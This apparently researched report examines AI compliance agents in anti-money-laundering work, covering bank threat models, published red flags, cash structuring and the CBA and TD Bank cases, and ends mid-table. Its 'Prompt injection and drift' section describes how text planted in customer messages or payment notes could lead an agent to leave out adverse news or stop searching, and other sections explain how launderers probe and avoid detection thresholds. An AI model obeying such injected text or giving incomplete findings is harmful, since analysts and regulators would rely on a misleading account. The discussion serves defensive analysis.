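# How AI anti-money-laundering agents hold up against criminals who probe and adapt

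## Anti-money-laundering checks and the work language models do in them

Money laundering is moving and disguising the proceeds of crime so that they pass for lawful money. Anti-money-laundering (AML) laws require banks and payment firms to establish who their customers are, monitor the money that passes through their accounts, and report what looks suspicious. For decades people did most of this work, helped by software that applied fixed rules. Banks have now begun to hand parts of it to compliance agents, systems that use a large language model (the kind of software behind chatbots) to read documents, query databases, search for news and write up the findings.

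A compliance agent handles material from the people it checks. Unlike most users of office software, some of these people gain from deceiving it, and they can try again after a refusal. *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime*, by the consultancy McKinsey, cites an Interpol estimate that the financial industry detects about 2 percent of financial crime flows worldwide. Any such estimate is rough, but even if the true share were several times larger, most of the money would go undetected.

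### One customer, from application to report

Suppose the owner of a small import company, registered a month ago, applies for a business account by phone. The company imports nothing. The owner wants a mule account, which receives criminal money and passes it on for someone else, in this case the takings of an online scam. Nobody at the bank will meet the owner, which is not unusual. In Hong Kong, customers opened 74% of new accounts remotely in the last quarter of 2025, according to *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks.

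The bank begins with an identity check. This is part of "know your customer" (KYC), the work of establishing who a customer is and what risk they pose, at account opening and afterwards. The owner sends a picture of a passport, a photograph of their face, the company's registration papers and a statement of who owns it. Whether staff or software makes the decision varies by bank. One large bank in the HKMA report built an "application engine" that scores business applicants on the device they use, on business records and on links with earlier applications. Within limits set by the bank's staff, the engine passes an application, rejects it or sends it to staff for review.

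The bank then screens the names of the company, its owner and its directors against sanctions lists, lists of political office holders and news reports. News or public records that link a person or company to crime or other risk are called adverse media. Common names produce many false matches, so an analyst has to decide whether the person on the list is the person applying. A true sanctions match ends the application, but with an old story about a fraud inquiry, the analyst has to judge how much it matters.

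The bank uses all this to give the customer a risk rating, typically low, medium or high. A scoring model proposes the rating, and compliance staff can overrule it. A high rating brings enhanced due diligence, a deeper inquiry into the customer's business and the source of its money, so the owner of the import company would prefer a medium rating. At the bank with the application engine, a newer machine learning model gave a high rating to 42% of customers, whom the older rules had rated medium. Staff escalated 70% of these for investigation, and the bank ended its relationship with 40% over financial crime concerns. HKMA leaves it unclear whether the 40% is a share of the re-rated customers or of the escalated ones. Either way, the older rules had given a medium rating to many customers whom the bank later dropped.

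Once the account is open, the bank begins transaction monitoring, in which automated rules and models raise alerts, for instance when money leaves almost as soon as it arrives. Banks take many of these rules from typology reports, which are official descriptions of laundering methods and their warning signs. Compliance and data staff choose the rules and thresholds, but no person looks at individual payments until an alert appears. At one global bank in the HKMA report, the system covers more than a billion transactions a month.

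An analyst then reviews the alert and either closes it as explained or passes it to an investigator, who collects records, traces the payments and may ask the customer for invoices or contracts. If the activity still looks suspicious, the investigator or a compliance officer decides whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report to the authorities about suspected crime. US banks file SARs with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, within 30 calendar days of detection, or 60 if they cannot identify a suspect. The narrative, a written account of who did what, when, where and how, takes the most labour. FinCEN estimates that the final stages of preparing a SAR take between 25 and 315 minutes.

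### Where agents have entered the chain

Those figures come from *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system built to draft the narrative. The team first gave raw case data to general models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. Simple cases went reasonably well. In cases with several subjects, overlapping crimes and long transaction histories, the models invented interactions and payments despite explicit instructions to add nothing, and investigators spent as much time correcting the drafts as the drafts had saved.

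The system divides the work among several agents. Software first turns the alert data into structured summaries, and a privacy layer masks sensitive details before any outside model receives them. A crime-type agent then uses conventional decision-tree models to rank the likely offences. Based on that ranking, a planning agent starts separate agents to examine the speed and volume of payments, high-risk countries, and the text of customer messages and payment notes. Another agent fetches outside news stories and sanctions data. A narrative agent writes a draft from these findings, a validation agent checks it against the underlying data and the regulations, and a human investigator edits the result. The investigator's corrections are used to improve later drafts.

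Six investigators at a global fintech company rated the drafts from 1 to 5, giving average scores of 3.52 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency. Dividing these scores by five gives the percentages that Naik and colleagues report when they describe the drafts as 70% complete on average and put the time saved at around 61%. Neither percentage measures how much of a draft was complete or how much time was saved, and an efficiency score of 3.06 is about the middle of the scale. The investigators evidently found the drafts useful, but their ratings cannot show how well the system works when a customer writes messages and payment notes to mislead it.

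Outside the research literature, the evidence is thinner and much of it comes from sellers. The clearest deployed case is First National Bank of Omaha, a US bank with $34.6 billion in assets. Its software supplier, Nasdaq Verafin, says in *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage* that two agents, one for enhanced due diligence and one for sanctions alerts, cut the time staff spend on that work by 50%. Crosman (2026), in *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*, attributes much the same claim to the bank itself. S&P Global (2026) reported that the chief executive of Pinnacle Financial Partners, another US bank, listed AML among the AI uses "already deployed" but did not specify whether language models do the work.

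The consultancy KPMG interviewed 20 compliance leaders at US banks in early 2026. *Mind the gaps*, its report, states that in some uses AI already fills in 50 to 70 percent of the SAR narrative, and agents in sanctions screening eliminate 80 to 90 percent of false-positive alerts. KPMG sells services of this kind, and the interviewees are anonymous. The second figure would also include any alert that a launderer had successfully explained away, because an alert counts as a false positive once somebody judges it false.

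Several of the best-known projects were still plans or pilots when their owners described them:

- Goldman Sachs is building onboarding agents with Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. They read documents, extract names and ownership links, and judge whether to ask the client for another paper, as its chief information officer, Marco Argenti, explained in American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding*. Argenti called the work "in the early stages" and gave no launch date, according to OODA Loop's *Goldman Sachs is tapping Anthropic's AI model to automate accounting, compliance roles*.
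- The banking software firm FIS (2026) announced an investigation agent in May 2026, also with Anthropic. BMO and Amalgamated Bank were helping to develop it, and FIS planned general release for the second half of the year. The announcement promises to shorten investigations "from hours to minutes" in one place and "from days to minutes" in another, which suggests a hope more than a result.
- JP Morgan planned an onboarding system that would cut a process of up to five days to less than a minute, according to the trade article *Banks eye agentic AI to streamline KYC workflows*.

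The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which as a supervisor has less reason to exaggerate, found in June 2026 that a majority of Hong Kong banks reported using AI in risk or compliance. Only a few said it supported decisions beyond making workflows run better, and fewer still let autonomous agents work in core detection. The banks mostly used AI to summarise cases, sort alerts and draft text. HKMA was pushing them to go further, and *Supporting Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), the letter it sent to banks with the report, announced a workshop on agents for the next day. In the United States, FinCEN's proposed rule of April 2026 would encourage banks to show their effectiveness through, among other things, "artificial intelligence, federated learning, or other advanced monitoring tools", as quoted in Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally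 Reform BSA/AML Compliance*.

Regulators and bankers mostly agree that people must keep the final say. One bank executive told KPMG that "a computer cannot be the last actor on an audit log" for a SAR decision. The European Union (2024) requires "meaningful human intervention" in decisions to accept, refuse or keep a customer where automated systems are involved. Raymond Chan, who heads AML enforcement at HKMA, said AI applications now sometimes make decisions themselves, and warned that the regulator would never accept a bank blaming the machine for a problem (The Standard, *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA*, 2026).

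But a human signature on the SAR protects less than it appears to. The import company's owner can escape before anyone considers filing, if an agent dismisses the name match or summarises the alert so blandly that a busy analyst closes it. In *From Automation to Intelligence*, published by Nasdaq Verafin, Taylor (2026) expects banks to grow comfortable with automatic decisions in lower-risk cases. That makes commercial sense, but it would give launderers a strong reason to make their cases look lower-risk.

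### What the customer controls and what the customer learns

Security engineers begin with a threat model, which describes what an attacker can do and observe, and what the attacker spends or risks on each attempt. Below is a rough one for an attacker who is a bank customer.

| Control | What the customer supplies | What the customer learns | What a failed attempt costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Documents, photographs, ownership statements | Approval, refusal, delay or a request for more papers | Papers, and perhaps an identity, that the bank may recognise next time |
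| Screening | Names, and some of the web pages about them | Usually only the overall answer to the application | The application |
| Risk rating | The stated business and expected activity | Little directly; extra questions hint at a high rating | Closer attention later |
| Transaction monitoring | Transactions and the notes attached to them | Whether a payment goes through, waits or stops | The payment, and possibly the account |
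| Alert review | Explanations, invoices, contracts | Questions, silence or a freeze | The account and the money in it |
| SAR | Nothing directly | By law nothing; perhaps a closed account | The account, and possibly a police inquiry |

A probe is an attempt that someone makes at least partly to learn how a control responds. An applicant who receives a bare refusal learns only that something in the application was wrong. A request for a particular document reveals more, because it indicates which part failed to convince the bank. Whether to make such a request is the kind of small decision that Goldman wants its agents to take. Banks cannot simply stop making these requests, because honest customers need them, but they can link a new application to earlier ones, as the application engine in Hong Kong does, so that the record of a second attempt includes the first.

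Faster checks also make probing easier. When a bank takes five days to answer, a dishonest applicant learns little and staff have time to notice a pattern. An answer in under a minute, which JP Morgan had in mind, removes most of that delay for honest and dishonest customers alike. Probing is riskier at later stages, where the bank can freeze the criminal's money.

The SAR is the one point where the law deliberately cuts off feedback to criminals. US law forbids a bank and its staff to tell anyone involved in a transaction that they have reported it, and other countries have similar bans on "tipping off". But a bank that no longer wants a customer will close the account, and the customer will notice. A single closure reveals little, because banks also close accounts for ordinary commercial reasons. Someone who controls many accounts can learn more by comparing the ones that were closed with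 the ones that were not. The bank can avoid giving this information away by leaving an account open, but money then keeps moving through it. Investigating authorities sometimes ask a bank to keep an account open so that the customer isn't alerted.

Argenti rejects the idea that software is easier to fool because it can't sense that something is off. Argenti told American Banker that people are the most vulnerable link in phishing and social engineering, and that their instincts weaken towards the end of a shift. That is a fair point, but phishing mostly involves strangers persuading employees to give them access, so its history doesn't show how human and machine reviewers compare on the same forged papers. Two analysts will also tend to miss different things, whereas a bank that runs one model on every application may well make the same mistake whenever it meets the same trick, so an applicant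 who finds a trick that works could reuse it. Argenti prefers to have people and AI work together, but this helps only if the people look at the documents and not just at the agent's summary of them.

### Prompt injection and drift

A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one run of text, with no firm separation between them. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in the material that the model treats as an instruction. A forged invoice gives the agent a false fact that the agent or a person can check, but injected text interferes with the task itself. For example, an agent told to list the bad news about a company might leave some out or stop looking. Co-Investigator AI's agents could encounter injected text in the customer messages, payment notes and outside news they read. Its privacy layer masks confidential details, but Naik and colleagues did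 not design it to catch hostile instructions. Engineers usually assume that some injected text will get through and try to limit the harm. They deny the agent that reads outside material any power to close a case, use ordinary software to check its findings against the records, and send disagreements to a person who reads the originals.

Drift is a slower problem and can happen without any trick. A detector learns, or its designers assume, that certain inputs go with certain risks, and then conditions change. Sometimes the inputs change. Transactions on Hong Kong's instant payment system more than tripled in four years, by HKMA's index, and a model tuned to the old volume would classify much of the new traffic as unusual, although most of it is innocent. In other cases the inputs stay the same but the risk they indicate changes. Suppose a bank treats a long, quiet account history as a sign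 of low risk, and criminals start to recruit people with such accounts. The histories look the same as before, but they are no longer good evidence of low risk.

Either change is called adversarial drift when people cause it by adapting to the detector. The first kind is easier to see, because a bank can compare this month's inputs with last year's. The second shows up only in outcomes, and proof that an account was laundering money may arrive weeks or months after the bank approved it, if it arrives at all. The Forrester analyst Indranil Bandyopadhyay warned in American Banker that a supplier's update can alter a language model's behaviour, so a bank that uses one may see a sudden fall in alerts because criminals have adapted or only because the software has changed.

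## Published warning signs: what typology reports tell banks and criminals

Any one bank sees few proven cases of laundering, so banks also learn from cases found elsewhere. Public agencies collect these cases in typology reports, which describe warning signs, usually called red flags. Anyone, including launderers, can download the published reports.

### From a case to a rule

A typology report begins with the SARs that banks send to a financial intelligence unit, the public body that analyses them, which is FinCEN in the United States and AUSTRAC in Australia. Analysts there compare the SARs with one another and with police investigations, write up some of the cases without names, and pick out the behaviour that recurs. AUSTRAC's *Typologies and case studies report 2009* contains 42 case studies, on crimes from drug trafficking to credit card fraud, and many red flags. AUSTRAC drew an earlier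 list of red flags from the case studies in its 2007 report. It warned firms not to treat that list as exhaustive, and said that a single red flag may not point to a crime.

A bank can easily lose both cautions when it turns a warning sign into a software rule. A report might list money that leaves a new account soon after it arrives. To write the rule, somebody has to decide how new, how soon and how much, which a general description seldom specifies. In Oracle's *OFSCA User Guide*, a manual for setting up transaction monitoring, the user selects red flags, chooses among the scenarios that the software recommends, uploads transaction data and reviews the suggested thresholds. The resulting thresholds are the bank's own, so a criminal who has read the typology report knows what the bank is looking for but has to probe to find the thresholds.

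Warning signs also enter training data, but less directly. When a rule raises an alert and an investigator files a SAR, the bank has an example labelled suspicious. It may later train a model on thousands of these examples, so the model learns mostly from behaviour that a list of warning signs already described. The same data includes laundering that triggered no rule, labelled as normal.

Staff can also write the warning signs into a compliance agent's instructions, or let the agent look them up in a library of official reports. Banks and their suppliers publish little about how they do this, but Co-Investigator AI has separate checks for the speed of payments and for high-risk countries, which resemble the headings of a typology report. Developers have probably also trained the underlying language models on many such reports, because they are public, and the same is probably true of any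 model that a criminal uses.

An agent's written instructions need updating as published warnings change. FinCEN's *Alerts/Advisories/Notices/Bulletins/Fact Sheets*, the bureau's list of its warnings, marks two alerts on Israeli extremist violence in the West Bank as rescinded in January 2025. An agent whose instructions quoted those alerts would keep applying them until somebody edited the text.

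### How old a warning is when it appears

The same list gives a rough estimate of the delay. On 1 November 2022 FinCEN published an analysis of ransomware in the reports it held for July to December 2021. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) The earliest material was about 16 months old on publication and the latest about 10. If those dates are when the reports were filed, the payments were older still.

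That delay varies. FinCEN had published its analysis of the previous half-year on 15 October 2021, nine and a half months after the period began. Neither figure includes the earlier years in which criminals were already collecting ransomware payments, or the time a bank needs to build and test a rule. For this kind of analysis, it seems fair to guess that a working rule comes a year to a year and a half after the first reports in the sample.

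Agencies can move much faster when they have to. FinCEN warned banks about Russian sanctions evasion on 7 March 2022, less than two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine. But a warning that early has to rest largely on what officials expect criminals to do, and the title of FinCEN's alert refers to "potential" evasion attempts.

### Cases and forecasts in the FATF Horizon Scan

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets global AML standards, also mixes what it has observed with what it expects in its December 2025 "Horizon Scan", *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*. Deepfakes are AI-made videos, images or voices that imitate real people. FinCEN issued an alert about them in November 2024, and FATF names them again in a later paper on cyber-enabled fraud.

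The scan reports several real cases, without naming the countries. In one, criminals merged details from stolen identity documents with their own and used the combined identities to open bank accounts. In another, a finance chief sent $25 million to a fraudulent account after a video meeting with deepfaked executives. In a third, criminals promoted a fraudulent share offering with a fake news broadcast, moved the proceeds into cryptocurrency, and used deepfakes to pass the identity checks on their wallets. In each case the criminals deceived a person or defeated an identity check, and FATF does not report that AI shaped the payments themselves.

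The scan then describes four scenarios, "including several drawn from real-world cases", but does not specify which. The table compares these scenarios and two further warnings with the cases the scan reports.

| Part of the scan | What it describes | Nearest reported case in the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1: false paper trail | Generative AI produces invoices that make criminal money look like payment for services | A company under suspicion sent its bank photographs of its premises that resembled an earlier forgery |
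| Scenario 2: automated launderer | A professional's AI agents make purchases, deposits and transfers across a series of accounts | None |
| Scenario 3: managed mules | AI agents recruit account holders and run hundreds of mule accounts, with deepfakes for identity checks | Deepfakes passed identity checks; no case of automated mule management |
| Scenario 4: sanctions adviser | A specialist uses a language model to search laws and rank countries by the weakness of their controls | None |
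| Avoiding red flags | AI learns from typology reports which behaviour to avoid | None |
| Synthetic transactions | AI trained on ordinary payments generates criminal ones that resemble them | None |

The third scenario looks most like a real investigation because it gives a scale of millions of dollars a month through online gambling, but it is unclear how much of the automation anyone has observed. In a personal article, *Global governance gap*, Swain (2026), co-chair of a FATF working group on laundering risks, describes AI agents operating "millions of mule accounts", compared with hundreds in the scan. Swain does not justify the larger number.

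FATF says that criminals can train AI on typology reports and official guidance to recognise red flags and avoid them. A careful launderer could always read the reports, but AI reduces the labour. A model can compare reports from many countries and apply them to hundreds of accounts, where a human organiser would get tired or careless.

But criminals who know a warning sign can't always avoid it easily. Better forgeries can fix inconsistent paperwork. Rapid withdrawal is much harder to avoid, because the bank can freeze any stolen money still in the account when the victim complains. Publication should therefore weaken signs like inconsistent paperwork much more than signs like rapid withdrawal, and a bank can take this into account when it has to choose where to focus.

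FATF suggests that future launderers could go further and train models on large collections of genuine payments, such as payrolls or trade payments, to generate synthetic transactions with the same statistical patterns. A monitoring system that looks for unusual payments would then find few to flag. The scan first describes this as something launderers "could" do and two pages later as something AI already enables, but it gives no case in between to support the stronger claim.

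The idea is plausible but has limits. The launderer needs a lot of real payment data, which is why FATF treats the security of banks' data as part of the defence. An account that looks ordinary by itself may still share a device or counterparties with other accounts. The money also has to come from the victims and reach the criminals, however natural the payments in between look. FATF's list of possible defences starts with analysing the links between accounts, and also includes sharing intelligence between firms and repeatedly attacking one's own models to find their weaknesses.

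### Whether to publish the signs

The main argument against keeping the lists secret, even if criminals can learn from them, is the number of firms that need them. The readers of FATF's horizon scan include many businesses that no confidential banking network would admit. Isle of Man GSC's *FATF release AI and Deepfake Horizon Scan* (2026) passed the scan on to gambling firms in January, and Ministry of Law's *FATF Publications* (2026) did the same in March for Singapore's regulated dealers in precious stones and metals. In Australia, the law requires firms to take the regulator's relevant guidance into account when they assess their risks, according to AUSTRAC's *Risks and indicators of suspicious activity*, so they need access to that guidance.

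Criminals also look for small firms. According to the Consumer Federation of America's *Follow the Money* (2026), they often seek out banks with poor fraud defences, including some that have only recently begun to offer online banking, and flood them with applications. A secret list that protected only the largest banks would push some of these criminals towards the others.

The case for secrecy is strongest for details such as thresholds and combinations of red flags. Singapore has applied this to COSMIC, a platform on which banks share information about suspicious customers. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, launched it in April 2024 with six large banks. A bank may request information about a customer from another bank, volunteer it, or put the customer on a shared watchlist. The customer must show several red flags before a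 bank may share anything, and MAS sets a higher threshold for each successive step. Alvin Tan, a minister of state, told parliament that the thresholds and combinations of flags must stay confidential so that criminals cannot get round them (Caproasia, *Singapore Amends Financial Services & Markets Bill 2022*, 2023).

MAS did publish general examples, such as evasive answers, documents that do not appear genuine, and seemingly unrelated companies that may share an owner (Global Compliance News, *Singapore MAS proposes information sharing platform to prevent money laundering terrorism financing*, 2021). The industry association ASIFMA (2021) accepted the reason for secrecy but asked for more examples, scenarios and templates to show firms how the platform was meant to work. FinCEN likewise issues both public and non-public advisories, so the practical question is how much detail to publish.

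In COSMIC's first year, the participating banks filed 461 additional suspicious transaction reports, Singapore's name for SARs, covering S$1.6 billion (US$1.2 billion). They also closed 1,152 accounts and put another 91 customers under closer monitoring, according to FATF's *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026). *S’pore tough on financial crime but some improvements needed* (Sun, 2026) reported that the platform also led to the detection of two suspicious networks. These numbers are substantial for six banks that share voluntarily, but they count what the banks did, and closing an account doesn't prove that the customer laundered money. They also don't show that keeping the flags secret helped, because the banks began sharing customer information at the same time, and that alone could explain the results.

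Sharing information through COSMIC makes it harder for criminals to probe one bank after another, a weakness that public lists don't address. It covers people who have applied to a bank as well as its present and former customers, so the next participating bank may already know about someone whom another has refused. This works only among participating banks, however. Adam Maniam, a lawyer quoted in Singapore Law Watch's *New digital platform allowing banks to exchange information on suspicious customers launched*, doubted that COSMIC would help much with laundering that crosses borders, as much of it does. In August 2026, Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* reported that MAS would add more major banks and more kinds of crime over two years. Fintech News Singapore notes that MAS has to weigh this against customers' privacy and the danger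 that banks will drop innocent customers.

Fair treatment of customers also limits how secret the criteria can be. Singapore expects its banks to let customers explain unusual behaviour, and may not let them end a relationship on COSMIC information alone. The bank's questions hint at its criteria, as they do at account opening, so keeping thresholds secret only delays criminals, and banks should expect to change them.

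On balance, it seems right to publish the general warning signs but withhold the thresholds and combinations. A small firm gains most from learning that a method exists, which the launderers using it already know. The exact settings are more useful to someone trying to stay just within them than to the firm.

### What an agent with only a list will miss

Suppose the bank that received the import company's application gives its compliance agent the published red flags and tells it to check them one by one. The company's owner has read them too, so its documents are consistent, its answers are prompt, and the agent reports no red flags.

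The value of a clean result depends on how many launderers still show the listed signs. As an invented example, if 80% of launderers and 10% of honest customers show at least one sign, a clean result cuts the odds that a customer is a launderer to less than a quarter of their previous level (20% divided by 90%). If launderers then adapt until only 30% of them show a sign, a clean result cuts the odds only to almost four fifths of that level (70% divided by 90%). The agent's report would look the same in both cases, and a busy analyst would probably trust it equally.

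The agent will also miss methods too new for any report, which by the estimate above may mean a year or more of cases, and evidence outside the file it is reviewing. In the FATF scan's case of the suspicious photographs, the bank had noticed abnormal payments and asked the company for pictures of its premises. Software then found that the background closely resembled a counterfeit document from an earlier high-risk customer. An agent that saw only this company's file could have recorded that the customer had supplied the photographs and investigated no further. The remedy is to give the agent, or separate software, access to earlier cases, and to check whether the money makes sense for the business even when no listed sign is present.

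Banks can also check whether a published sign is becoming less useful by comparing how often it appears, before and after publication, in alerts and in cases that investigators later confirm. If alerts for the sign fall while confirmed laundering does not, and the bank has not changed its rules or software, the launderers have probably adapted. If both fall, the launderers may have given up or moved to a bank that doesn't use the report.

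## Cash structuring and the laundering networks at TD Bank

US banks must file a currency transaction report (CTR) for any cash transaction above $10,000. This threshold is public because it is set by law, whereas a bank can keep its own alert thresholds secret. Some people avoid the report by splitting their cash into smaller transactions, which is called structuring. Launderers did this for decades without AI, so there is a long record of how people adapt to a public rule.

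### Why splitting a deposit is a crime

A CTR should name both the account holder and the person who hands over the cash. It gives investigators a record even when nobody at the bank suspects anything, and structuring prevents that record from being created.

Several US appeals courts once held that structuring was not a crime. Congress made it one in 1986, according to the Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, an entry in its manual for prosecutors. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew structuring was illegal. The ruling forced prosecutors to drop many cases, and later that year Congress changed the law so that they now need to prove only that the defendant meant to evade the reporting requirement.

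The offence therefore doesn't depend on where the money came from. A shopkeeper commits it by splitting honest takings into smaller deposits to avoid a CTR. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual for US bank examiners, explains that the legal definition covers any amount of cash, at any number of banks, over any number of days. The same statute forbids causing a bank to file a CTR that leaves out something important, such as the name of the person depositing the cash.

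### How banks detect it

Banks begin by adding up related deposits. If a bank knows that several cash deposits on one business day are by or for the same person, it must treat them as a single transaction, even when they are made at different branches (FFIEC, *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*). This rule depends on what the bank knows, and deposits under several names look unrelated until somebody connects them. Deposits on different days don't count together for a currency transaction report, but they are still structuring if the purpose is to avoid one, according to FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting Structuring*. Banks therefore also need to total cash over longer periods and across accounts that share an address, a device or a recipient.

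They can also look at the whole spread of deposit sizes. The number of cash deposits normally falls fairly smoothly as the amount rises. If many customers are avoiding the threshold, more deposits than expected fall just below it. The invented figures below show one month at a bank. The expected counts come from a smooth curve fitted to the bands well away from $10,000.

| Size of cash deposit | Actual deposits | Expected deposits | Difference |
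|---|---|---|---|
| $7,001 to $8,000 | 350 | 345 | +5 |
| $8,001 to $9,000 | 290 | 295 | −5 |
| $9,001 to $10,000 | 610 | 250 | +360 |
| $10,001 to $11,000 | 150 | 215 | −65 |
| $11,001 to $12,000 | 180 | 185 | −5 |

If customers acted independently, chance would typically move an expected count of 250 by about 16 (its square root) either way, so an excess of 360 is far too large to be chance. The two bands above the threshold have only 70 fewer deposits than expected, so customers who trimmed a slightly larger deposit could account for about 70 of the extra deposits. The rest probably came from people who split much larger sums.

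The test detects a pattern across many deposits but can't identify which of the 610 are criminal. A shop whose insurance covers only $10,000 of cash on the premises has an innocent reason to deposit that much at a time. FFIEC warns examiners not to assume structuring from two deposits slightly under the threshold in the same week. In October 2025, the US regulator of credit unions and other agencies confirmed that amounts near $10,000 do not by themselves require a SAR (NCUA, 2025). So a compliance agent that finds such deposits should look into the customer's business and history before filing a SAR, because filing without that check will mostly produce useless reports.

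Launderers can escape this test by keeping deposits well below the threshold. But they then need more deposits to bank the same sum, and each one adds to the totals over time and across accounts.

### The lower thresholds at the US border

If people arrange their cash around a reporting threshold, the excess of transactions just below it should move when the threshold moves. FinCEN, which receives the CTRs, has unintentionally created the conditions to test this. It can order extra reporting in specific areas for up to 180 days at a time. In March 2025 it set a threshold of $200 for money services businesses, such as money transmitters and cheque cashers, in 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas, according to RegReport's *FinCEN order ramps up CTR filing by money services businesses* (2025).

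Six months later FinCEN raised the reporting threshold to $1,000 to reduce the burden on legitimate businesses, and widened the area to entire counties (*FinCEN Expands Southwest Border GTO, Raises Reporting Threshold*). From March 2026 the order covered parts of Arizona, California, New Mexico and Texas (Money Laundering News, *FinCEN Issues Expanded Southwest Border Geographic Targeting Order*, 2026). The current version, FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), runs until 1 March 2027. It keeps the $1,000 threshold but applies only in parts of Texas and New Mexico, and court injunctions exempt some Texas firms.

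FinCEN evidently expects people to adapt, because it encourages firms to file voluntary SARs on transactions arranged to evade the $1,000 threshold. But its orders and announcements include no data on whether customers changed their behaviour. The closest figures are on firms' compliance, from a December 2025 operation that targeted more than 100 border firms. It produced six notices of investigation, dozens of referrals for examination and over 50 warning letters, according to NASCUS's *Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) Updates* (2025).

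FinCEN couldn't get the answer from the new CTRs alone, because they cover transactions at or above the lowered threshold, and any excess of transactions would appear just below it, where firms file nothing. FinCEN would need the firms' own records from before and after each order, including those of firms in neighbouring areas where customers might have gone. The exempt firms in Texas would make a useful comparison, although they may also attract people who want to avoid the report.

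### Deposit machines at Commonwealth Bank

Criminals can also adapt when a bank opens a new channel. In May 2012 Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced machines that count cash and let the account holder send it abroad as soon as it is credited, which happens immediately. Anyone could deposit anonymously, and the bank set no daily limit. In an agreed statement published with its *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018), the bank admitted that it hadn't assessed the laundering risk before the launch. Customers deposited about A$89 million through the machines between June and November 2012, and A$5.8 billion in the first half of 2016.

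AUSTRAC sued the bank in 2017. In its *Amended Statement of Claim* (2017), AUSTRAC alleged that one syndicate deposited A$20.6 million in 30 accounts, 29 of them in false names, between December 2014 and August 2015. The bank later admitted that members of the syndicate had opened 29 accounts with false identification, and a court jailed two men.

Of the syndicate's 2,525 deposits, 2,462 (97.5%) were below the Australian reporting threshold of A$10,000. That share doesn't show structuring by itself, because most honest cash deposits are also below the threshold. AUSTRAC's claim doesn't give the spread of amounts for other customers, so nobody can run the threshold test on its figures. The stronger evidence is the combination of recently opened accounts, repeated cash deposits at the machines and transfers to Hong Kong.

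The bank noticed the pattern fairly soon. It filed SARs on one account in late February 2015 and on another in March, and on 14 April it reported 16 accounts together. But it left them open. About A$14.3 million in cash went into those accounts in the first half of 2015, and A$9.2 million of it arrived after the April report.

On 1 July the federal police asked the bank to block withdrawals but keep accepting deposits, so that police could seize the money. That same day the bank sent letters closing the accounts of several of the customers. By late August the syndicate had laundered another A$4.8 million through 11 other accounts under false names. It used the same pattern, presumably because new accounts were easier to find than a new method. Searching newly opened accounts for the old pattern might have found these accounts early.

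The syndicate may have split its cash unnecessarily. In November 2012 the bank had added a transaction code to fix an error message in its online banking, but it didn't add the code to the software that reported large cash deposits. As a result, for almost three years it failed to report on time 53,506 machine deposits of A$10,000 or more, about 95% of the total. It discovered the fault only after AUSTRAC asked about two missing reports in August 2015. Customers can't see whether a bank has filed a report, so the syndicate had no obvious way to learn that the control it was avoiding hardly worked. Other syndicates made many deposits above the threshold, but nothing in the agreed statement suggests that they knew about the fault either.

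Commonwealth Bank also made it harder to follow suspicious customers over time. Its analysts' policy was not to file another SAR if they had reported similar activity on the same account in the previous three months, and the bank admitted 40 breaches of this kind. In July 2016 it rated the remaining risk of the machines as low, partly because it was already filing SARs about them. That reasoning is circular, because SARs reflect only the laundering that a bank catches.

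In December 2015, AUSTRAC sent banks a confidential brief that described the lack of daily limits as a "significant vulnerability". Commonwealth Bank introduced its first limits almost two years later and the last in April 2018. Criminals gained nothing from the brief, since it was not published, but the bank was slow to act on it. The Federal Court ordered the bank to pay a A$700 million penalty, according to Bright Law's *Case Note*.

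### What TD Bank left unmonitored

Commonwealth Bank's staff recognised the pattern but acted slowly, whereas TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, had removed much of the monitoring that could have raised an alert. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, file inaccurate CTRs and run an inadequate AML programme. The penalties totalled about $3 billion, according to Courthouse News' *TD Bank to pay $3 billion*.

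The bank accepted the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* as true. From 2014 to late 2022, it added no monitoring rules and made no substantive changes to its existing ones except to remove at least nine. Executives wanted budgets to stay flat from year to year and repeatedly postponed or cancelled improvements to save money.

From January 2018 to April 2024, the software covered only about 8% of transactions, or 26% by value, because the bank left out most cheques and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the network that carries much of the country's payroll and bill payments. The unmonitored transactions totalled $18.3 trillion. Most of that money was presumably legitimate, but the bank had no automated way to find the rest.

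In 2020 TD began applying two monitoring rules written for wire transfers to payments through Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals. The alert thresholds were so high that Zelle's payment limits made them almost impossible to reach. The bank still told its regulator that it was monitoring Zelle with these rules.

Threshold testing could have revealed alert thresholds set too high. Analysts examine activity just below a rule's threshold, and if they find cases that warrant a SAR, the bank should lower it. A senior TD executive assured an internal committee that the bank tested every rule this way, but between 2018 and 2022 it tested only one of about 40. Even testing every rule would have missed the payments that no rule covered, which is one reason to also review a random sample.

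### How the three networks came to light

Three laundering networks moved over $670 million through TD accounts. The Department of Justice's figures for each network add up to only about $636 million, and the department doesn't explain the difference in its statement.

| Network | Use of TD Bank | What the bank already knew | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Da Ying Sze's cash deposits | $474 million, January 2018 to February 2021 | Branch staff reported the activity; internal reports in 2020 listed it as extreme | Unspecified; Sze pleaded guilty in February 2022, four years after the activity began |
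| Jewellery shell companies | $123 million, March 2021 to March 2023 | The companies shared signatories from the start | Police alerted the bank after 13 months |
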